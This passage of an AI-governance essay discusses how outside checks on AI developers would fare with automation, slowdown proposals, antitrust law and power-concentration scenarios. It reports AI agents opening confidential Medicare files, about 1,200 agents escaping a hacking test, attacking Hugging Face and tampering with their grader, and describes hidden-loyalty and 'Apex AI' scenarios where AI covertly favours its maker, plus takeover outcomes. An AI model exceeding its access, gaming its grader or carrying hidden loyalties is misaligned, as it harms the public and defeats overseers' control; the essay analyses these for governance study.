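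The EU's powers are much stronger. The Commission can examine a model, including its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on the developer's account. A company with $20 billion of revenue could face a fine of $600 million. But the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the EU market, and it largely exempts research before that point. The Commission might never see a model used only to build other models, though it could examine the models it built once they went on sale.

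Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits starting in 2028, and California passed its own laws on AI auditors in 2026. But companies are changing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper by 22 researchers, cites tentative extrapolations that suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The first auditors in Illinois may arrive after a company has handed most of its research to AI, and they would have no earlier audit to show how many people used to be involved.

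An audit could also examine a company's safety tests thoroughly without checking whether anyone there still understands the research. *Comprehension Audits* proposes checking this directly, with binding "gates" where work must stop unless the company passes. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires such a check.

Officials can also investigate a company on their own initiative. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. An investigation can reveal much more than a quarterly summary, but it often begins after something has gone wrong and can take years.

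### How long the Medicare incident took to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took 32 to 91 days to learn what its agent had done, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. In total, the government was unaware of the incident for 72 to 101 days, or at least ten weeks. The median leading model is overtaken in about seven weeks, so an agent's developer may already have a better model by the time the victim learns what the old one did.

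A reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between OpenAI's discovery and its report. California's 15-day limit would have required an earlier report if OpenAI learned of the incident before 26 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward by at least a week.

However, these limits would probably not have applied. SB 53 covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads confidential files may do neither. When SB 53 does require a report, the report goes to California, not to the foreign government whose files the agent opened.

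A reporting deadline can only help once somebody has noticed the incident, and in this case noticing it probably took longer than reporting it. A company with fewer people would depend more on automatic monitoring to notice incidents. If its research had also become, say, twice as fast, it would make as much progress during a ten-week delay as it used to make in twenty weeks.

One incident cannot show how long such delays usually last, and a collection of reported incidents cannot either, because it leaves out those that nobody discovered.

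### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company does not have to wait for the company to report something. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has done more to keep this promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

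Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. But it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better than those for METR's study of the company's research speed, which let Anthropic withhold most of the reasoning behind one of the main estimates, as 80,000 Hours notes.

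In October METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and will not need permission to publish.

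Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice behind them. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. AI could help the team read more of them, but METR could still only report what it found, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

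Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Auditors had the same conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. No similar rule limits who can be an embedded evaluator.

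Non-profits can avoid the conflict of interest by using their own money, and Anthropic is discussing trials of this arrangement. But the non-profits would need donors who could fund scrutiny of several very large companies. Those donors may have interests of their own, and a company could still choose which non-profits to admit.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

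### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

The accord also leaves the companies considerable control over what an auditor sees and which risks it investigates. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers in October that voluntary pledges were not enough.

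The accord could still have some effect. Investors and journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could also be sued for misleading its customers or investors, though companies could avoid that risk by promising less.

### What employees can tell outsiders

Employees can put pressure on companies without waiting for an auditor. In July 2026, the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* publicly raised concern about the speed of AI development. Outsiders can learn from such a letter that people with inside knowledge are worried, but the employees usually cannot reveal the confidential evidence behind their concern, and companies do not have to respond.

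Two months later, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay with almost the same name, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The letter may have influenced him, but it is hard to tell how much, because several other things had happened by then. For example, researchers who warned publicly about the technology had left Anthropic.

Outside evaluators also rely on what employees tell them. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times for its study of the company's research speed. If a fraction f of the staff knows about a problem, the chance that 15 people chosen at random include at least one of them is

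P = 1 − (1 − f)¹⁵

The chance is 79 per cent if 100 people out of 1,000 know, but only 7 per cent if five do. An evaluator can improve the odds by choosing whom to interview, but that requires some idea of where the problem is. Casual conversations with employees are a good way to get that idea.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

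The law only partly protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who warn California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial catastrophic danger. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it doesn't cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR. Other California laws protect any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But an engineer who tells an outsider about a strange but legal instruction may have little protection.

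METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with their staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose what evaluators could not see. Private interviews would help most at companies with many employees, because managers at a company with only a few could easily guess who had talked.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can restrain an AI company, but it may also want to use the company's technology in ways the company considers dangerous. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fought over who should decide how Anthropic's technology could be used.

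Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic then wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes.

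In February 2026 the press reported that the department had threatened to make Anthropic comply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei still refused. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. The designation allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

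The department had based its action on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and considered the designation retaliation. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it.

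On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to prevent uses the contract allowed.

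Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The dispute shows that a large AI company can refuse the American government and stay in business. The contract was small for Anthropic, which has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and the appeals court's ruling did not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. But other companies that do military work had a new reason to avoid Anthropic, and losing their business could cost it much more than losing the contract did.

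Anthropic could decide what its own model would do, but it could not stop the military from buying another company's model. A refusal restrains the government only if every good supplier insists on the same limits. The three leading developers could all do so, but each could win business by loosening its limits.

A good argument for the department's side is that Anthropic was claiming too much power for itself. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and many people would not want a private company to decide how their country defends itself. But one of Anthropic's two conditions concerned surveillance of Americans, and a government that watches its citizens closely enough may become harder for them to vote out.

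"All lawful purposes" also offers less protection than it seems. In Forethought's scenario about hidden loyalties, an AI system follows any legal order and so helps the company's chief executive corrupt the AI system that will replace it. A government is in a stronger position than any executive, because it can interpret the law in its own favour or try to change it. Soldiers and officials can refuse a lawful order they find monstrous, at some risk to themselves, but a model that accepts every lawful purpose would carry it out. The appeals court's ruling gives companies that want military contracts a reason to build such models.

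### The checks that would outlast the staff

Suppose that a developer cut its research staff from a thousand people to twenty and let AI do the rest.

| Check | What it would lose | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, resignations and whistleblowing | Nearly everything | A few senior people who could still speak out |
| Incident reports | Most of the people who might notice an incident | The legal deadline, once somebody knows |
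| Embedded evaluators | Conversations with ordinary employees | Access to models and records, while the company allows it |
| Audits required by law | Employees to question | Whatever records and access the law guarantees |
| Investigations by the EU or the FTC | Tips about where to look | The power to demand documents and, in the EU, to examine models |
| The government's influence as a customer | Very little | The threat to buy elsewhere and make contractors do the same |

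Checks based on legal powers would best survive a cut in staff, because officials can demand records from twenty people as easily as from a thousand, and could question all twenty under oath. But officials would first have to suspect something, and suspicion has often started with an employee who talked. A scheduled audit doesn't need a tip, so it is particularly useful for checking a company with few employees. To replace what employees know, though, the auditor would need complete records of what the AI systems did and who instructed them.

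Voluntary arrangements are more fragile than the table suggests. If Anthropic expelled METR's team now, Anthropic's researchers would notice and some would probably protest. If automation had reduced the company to twenty people, most of them senior managers, it would risk less opposition from its staff. METR could still announce that it had lost access, but it could not see what the company did next.

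If AI companies had fewer staff, much more of the checking would therefore be left to governments. That would be reassuring if company executives were the greatest danger, provided the government had enough experts and wanted to use its powers. If the government itself were the danger, the remaining restraints would be mainly courts, elections and a few executives willing to refuse its demands. Anthropic's executives did refuse, and the four judges who ruled on the designations split two to two.

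## Whether one controlled developer would be safer than several

Competing AI developers can expose one another's mistakes, but competition can also push them to take risks. Some people who accept that automation concentrates influence therefore think society would be safer with a single, firmly controlled developer. Others want to spread AI widely, rely on rival states to restrain one another, or stop building more capable AI.

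### A single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual job. A merged project could stop to investigate a worrying test result without losing its lead to another Western company. There would also be fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five projects does so is

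1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

If racing made every project twice as dangerous, the chance would be about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and the projects' risks would not be independent. If all five trained their models in much the same way, a flaw in the method might cause all of them to fail or none, and five projects would then be hardly more dangerous than one.

A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government could guard one project as it guards its own secrets. Responsibility would also be clearer, because a parliament could question one director, who could not claim that competitors had forced the project to hurry.

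The main difficulty with a single project is that anyone who gained control of it, whether by winning an election, staging a coup or blackmailing the director, would control the best AI in the West. Forethought points out that giving the project's models a hidden loyalty would be easier, because fewer independent experts could expose it. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI, and it would probably be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

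A government could write rules against these dangers, for example by banning the project from political lobbying and letting many companies sell versions of its models. But a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so only while the rules required it. Forethought has seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

Merging American AI projects into one might not end the race with China. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but calls this very uncertain. Its conclusion depends partly on its view that AI with unintended goals has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thought the chance was 50 per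 cent might prefer the single project.

Market forces alone need not produce a monopoly. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can share the revenue and both make a profit. To stop one of them from getting far ahead, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips. A tenfold gap from software alone represents about 20 months of progress if software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, but little more than three months if it doubles every month. The rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage however fast AI improved, though each sale would create another copy that could be stolen.

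### An allied project and control of chips

Belfield proposes a more international arrangement, modelled on the control of nuclear technology. Each country would require developers to notify the government before training a very large model and, eventually, to get its approval. An International AI Agency would monitor these national rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models together, in partnership with companies.

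Scarce chips would give countries a reason to join the project. Belfield notes that each good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Having several governments involved would also make it harder for one president to take over the project.

However, the proposal assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly, as they would in a software explosion. Setting up all four institutions could also take decades. The agreement would also give the countries that control chip exports great power over other countries, so it might spread influence among allies while concentrating it globally.

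Forethought has since explored how governments could run such a project together, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but says most of the series is unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

### Several developers that check one another

A company can improve its competitors' behaviour by using their fear of losing staff and customers. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in those practices, and he calls this a "race to the top". Competitors also have the skill to find faults in one another's models and a good reason to publish what they find.

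But a careful developer can lose its lead. Leading models have recently stayed ahead for about seven weeks, so a company that spends two extra months on safety tests may release a model that is already second best. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic draws others into the race to build superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, in which case getting every company to match them would not be enough.

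Competition improves only what people outside the company can see. Customers can tell whether a model refuses to help a criminal, but not how many people inside the company checked its training data. Regulation could reduce the worst effects of racing without merging the companies. This is one reason Forethought leans towards having several developers, though it accepts that regulating such a new field well is hard.

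### Putting AI in everyone's hands

Open-weight models would take the idea of mutual checks much further. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no executive can withdraw it, and researchers anywhere can examine it. The main danger is that the developer can't withdraw it if people misuse it. Harmless use by almost everyone else would not offset the risk if one terrorist group could use it to make a biological weapon.

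Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, as an answer to this problem in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack. He compared this with Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped it keep a decentralised government.

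Buterin also ran nine Twitter polls asking his followers whether they would rather have a single group monopolise highly advanced AI or delay the technology by ten years. He named a different group in each poll, ranging from companies to governments and international bodies, and most respondents chose the delay every time. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but the polls suggest that a monopoly may be unpopular even when its owner sounds trustworthy.

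Defensive acceleration depends on defenders being ready in time. In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones by four to seven months. That may be long enough to repair a web browser but not to replace the software in every hospital. People with a free model would also need computers to run it. A company with a million chips could run far more copies than a village could, so free models would not give them equal influence.

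By January 2025 Buterin thought defence alone might not be enough. He suggested building AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. In an emergency, the world could then cut its AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This control would be central but hard to use for favouritism, because one approval would cover every chip and the bodies could not switch off their enemies' computers while leaving their friends' running.

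### Deterrence between states

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The paper argues that rival states would not let one country gain control of superintelligence. A state that feared falling hopelessly behind could spy on its rival's project, damage it through hacking or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Every government would know this, so none would dare make a rapid bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It also recommends that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen their own chip manufacturing.

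This form of deterrence has the advantage of requiring no trust between Washington and Beijing. But it depends on each state noticing the other's research, which is harder to see than a nuclear attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is. They could act too late or attack a harmless project. A software explosion would be especially hard to detect because it could take place in data centres already running at full capacity.

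Deterrence between states would also not protect people from their own governments. Two governments could deter each other for decades while each used AI to make itself impossible to remove.

### Stopping altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think these arrangements miss the main danger, because who builds an AI system far more intelligent than people matters much less than whether anyone does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of the systems they train, so a system may behave well in training and still pursue goals its developers did not intend. If it were far more intelligent than people, it could achieve those goals, and it would probably have no reason to keep anyone alive. They think a democratic government would be no more able to control it than a reckless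 company.

One proposed international treaty would prohibit anyone from having more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, and states would be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. If better software made smaller numbers of chips dangerous, inspectors would have to lower the limit and watch many more people.

Many researchers reject the premise that superintelligence would almost certainly escape control. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would, a ruler could seize power earlier with less capable AI that still obeys, so who controls AI would still matter before superintelligence exists.

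Other people support a ban partly because they fear the concentration of power. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement listed losses of freedom and civil liberties among its concerns, along with extinction, so a person could sign it even if they believed that superintelligence would obey its owners perfectly.

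A ban has two weaknesses as a remedy for concentration of power. It would leave existing AI with the companies that already have it, and if one government evaded the ban, that government would have no competitors.

### Slowing down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a compromise in September, under which AI development would continue but more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents. In July, about 1,200 of them had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, and hundreds had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also tried to interfere with the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics*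 (2026) fairly objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

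Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, but they may not have agreed to the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

Trump dismissed the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (quoted in TheWrap, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also rejected the plan, calling it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

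Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar accusation in June 2025, saying that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Huang argued that open development was the way to make AI safe. Nvidia sells most AI chips, so he has a strong interest in the race continuing.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. A hotline could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not slow AI development in either country. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, but none of their promises limits how fast they develop AI.

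Anthropic has meanwhile delayed its next model on its own. Amodei says the delay is at least six weeks, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That is nearly as long as a typical model stays in the lead, so the delay could be a real sacrifice. In November Amodei also called for a law setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

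In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is far too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it would take to make AI safe.

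### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders

The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on what it limits. Suppose the best models improve by 30 points a year on some scale and a competitor is 10 points behind. If only the leader halves its pace, the competitor catches up in eight months. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 10 points, but the competitor needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's current level.

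| What the agreement limits | What happens to a competitor that is behind |
|---|---|
| The leader's pace | It catches up |
| Everyone's pace, in the same proportion | It stays just as far behind |
| How capable a model can be before it passes safety tests | It catches up while the leader waits |
| Public release, but not research | It may fall further behind models it cannot see |
| Who can train frontier models | It may have to give up |

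Musk's suggestion belongs in the fourth row. If companies kept improving their models but stopped releasing the results, they would gain an advantage over everyone else, including the officials and auditors who are supposed to check them.

Critics of Amodei mostly fear the last row. Il Foglio compares his position to "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for an alliance in which one group wants a rule for moral reasons and another makes money from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competition. According to the article, one company plays both parts in this case.

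Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that a large company can easily afford an audit that would cripple a start-up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That averages $200 million a year, which would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but 40 per cent for one earning $500 million. A smaller developer would need less checking, however, and Belfield argues that rules triggered by very large amounts of computing would affect only a few companies and add little to their costs. These rules would be hardest on a company just large enough to become a serious competitor.

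Townhall also complained that Amodei's first essay ignored companies' liability for the harm their products do. In his second, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei says that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from being sued. That makes it harder to see the plan as only a way to protect Anthropic, though self-interest may still be one motive. When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for safety could make the shares more attractive.

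### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court that put an agreement to slow AI development in the first category would probably not consider arguments about safety.

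A close precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies could make a better case, since they have evidence of specific dangers, but they would be relying on much the same reasoning.

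Holland & Knight says a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that sharing details of cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law, but notes that this does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

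The companies disagree about what they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies could already talk about safety without one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had sought a much broader exemption that would let them slow down together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put an exemption into law.

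The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

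Companies have two safer routes. Each can decide independently to slow down, as Anthropic did, because the relevant part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying as part of the right to petition the government. Under such a law, Congress and regulators would set the pace instead of a group of chief executives. That would be an improvement only for people who fear the companies more than the government.

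### Which danger is hardest to undo

Whether people prefer one controlled developer or several depends largely on whether they most fear misuse by many people, a race among a few developers, or abuse by whoever controls the best AI. Some fear more than one of these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me" and that AI companies themselves are the next tier of risk.

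In the earlier example, five independent projects together had about a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and a single project had a 2 per cent chance. If permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, the single project would be safer only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than eight percentage points. If the five projects' risks were closely linked, even a small increase in the chance of dictatorship would make the single project the worse choice. Nobody knows any of these probabilities well enough to say which option is safer.

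Experience so far provides only limited evidence about whether one developer would be safer than several. Criminals already use AI, but none is known to have caused a catastrophe with it. The Hugging Face attack shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but not that competition was the cause, since a single project could make the same mistake. Nobody has used AI to seize a country, but that may be because armies and governments still depend mostly on people.

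The dangers also differ in how easily people could recover from them. A society could rebuild after most cyberattacks and many epidemics and learn to defend itself better, but it could not recover from an AI system that killed everyone. Dictatorships have usually ended when the ruler died, soldiers changed sides or another country intervened. A ruler with an obedient AI army and no foreign rivals could prevent defections and foreign intervention, and might leave AI systems in place to enforce his wishes after his death.

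While the risks are uncertain, it may be sensible to choose an arrangement that people can change later. A government could merge several developers if racing became too dangerous. Breaking up a single project that had grown more powerful than the government would be much harder, and recalling a model that anyone could download would be impossible. This favours keeping a few closely supervised developers for now, unless a race between them is likely to cause a disaster before the government can step in.

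## Possible outcomes and the decisions that separate them

Even if several developers were kept under supervision, executives could still take control of a company from within, a government could seize one, or people could gradually hand their decisions over to AI. Most hopes and fears about automation concern five outcomes, each of which depends on conditions that somebody could still change.

### Five outcomes

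| Outcome | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| A small group inside one company holds power | The company can do without most of its staff, its AI is far better than anyone else's or very widely used, and outsiders notice too late |
| A government takes over an automated developer | Officials can keep the research going without the researchers' consent, and courts and legislators do not stop them |
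| A few firms dominate the economy under law | AI does most paid work, and a few companies with few owners supply it, while courts and elections continue |
| Influence stays spread out, with better scrutiny | Many people keep real authority inside companies, customers have a choice of suppliers, and independent auditors have strong AI and full records |
| AI systems end up in control | People hand over important decisions and lose the ability to take them back |

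A company's leaders might have better AI than the government, but the government has soldiers, courts and control of the electricity supply. Which side won would depend heavily on when they came into conflict. The government can shut down the company's data centres while its army and ministries can still run without the company's models, but once they depend on those models, it may be unable to act against the company without disabling them.

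A few firms could dominate without anyone seizing power. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, but political parties use AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state benefits. A small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Most voters are getting richer and go along with it. Hadshar thinks even a generous society of this kind would be much worse than it could have been, because most people would have no part in deciding how to run it.

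She also lists several ways influence could stay spread out. If developers improved their models mainly by letting them think for longer, rather than through ever larger training runs, more companies could afford to compete. AI might also make direct democracy more practical by combining the views of millions of citizens. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and businesses, with checks among all four like those in a federal constitution. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers less help where the government is already the danger.

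*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the last outcome, permanent human disempowerment, happens only if people transfer important authority to AI, lose meaningful influence and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. A hospital that lets AI plan its operations has not lost control if its staff can overrule the plans and still know how to make their own. It would be much closer to losing control if, ten years later, everyone who knew how to make the plans had retired.

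### The "Apex AI" scenario

One outcome can turn into another. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional American company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. Its competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

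By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The council's AI systems favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect. These systems help defeat the president's attempt to block Apex's merger with a competitor. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, and the executives of the two companies shape every major decision, so they don't need to seize power openly, although they could.

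The best chance to prevent this comes in 2029, when the government designs the council. Three seats out of nine may sound harmless, but three members who always vote together need only two more votes for a majority. If each of the other six votes as if by tossing a coin, the chance that at least two of them side with Apex is

1 − (1 + 6)/2⁶ ≈ 89%

Apex would therefore win most votes even without biased advisers. The government could have let companies advise the council without voting, or bought its security and advice from several suppliers. This would have been easiest while Apex's competitors were only months behind.

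By the time of the merger, the president needs economic forecasts from AI that does not run on Apex's technology and auditors with models good enough to find the bias, both of which are much harder to get. He can propose blocking the merger but has no independent way to tell whether the warnings against doing so are true. By 2035 it is hard to see who could still change course, because the news and official advice that might reveal the problem pass through systems the two companies control.

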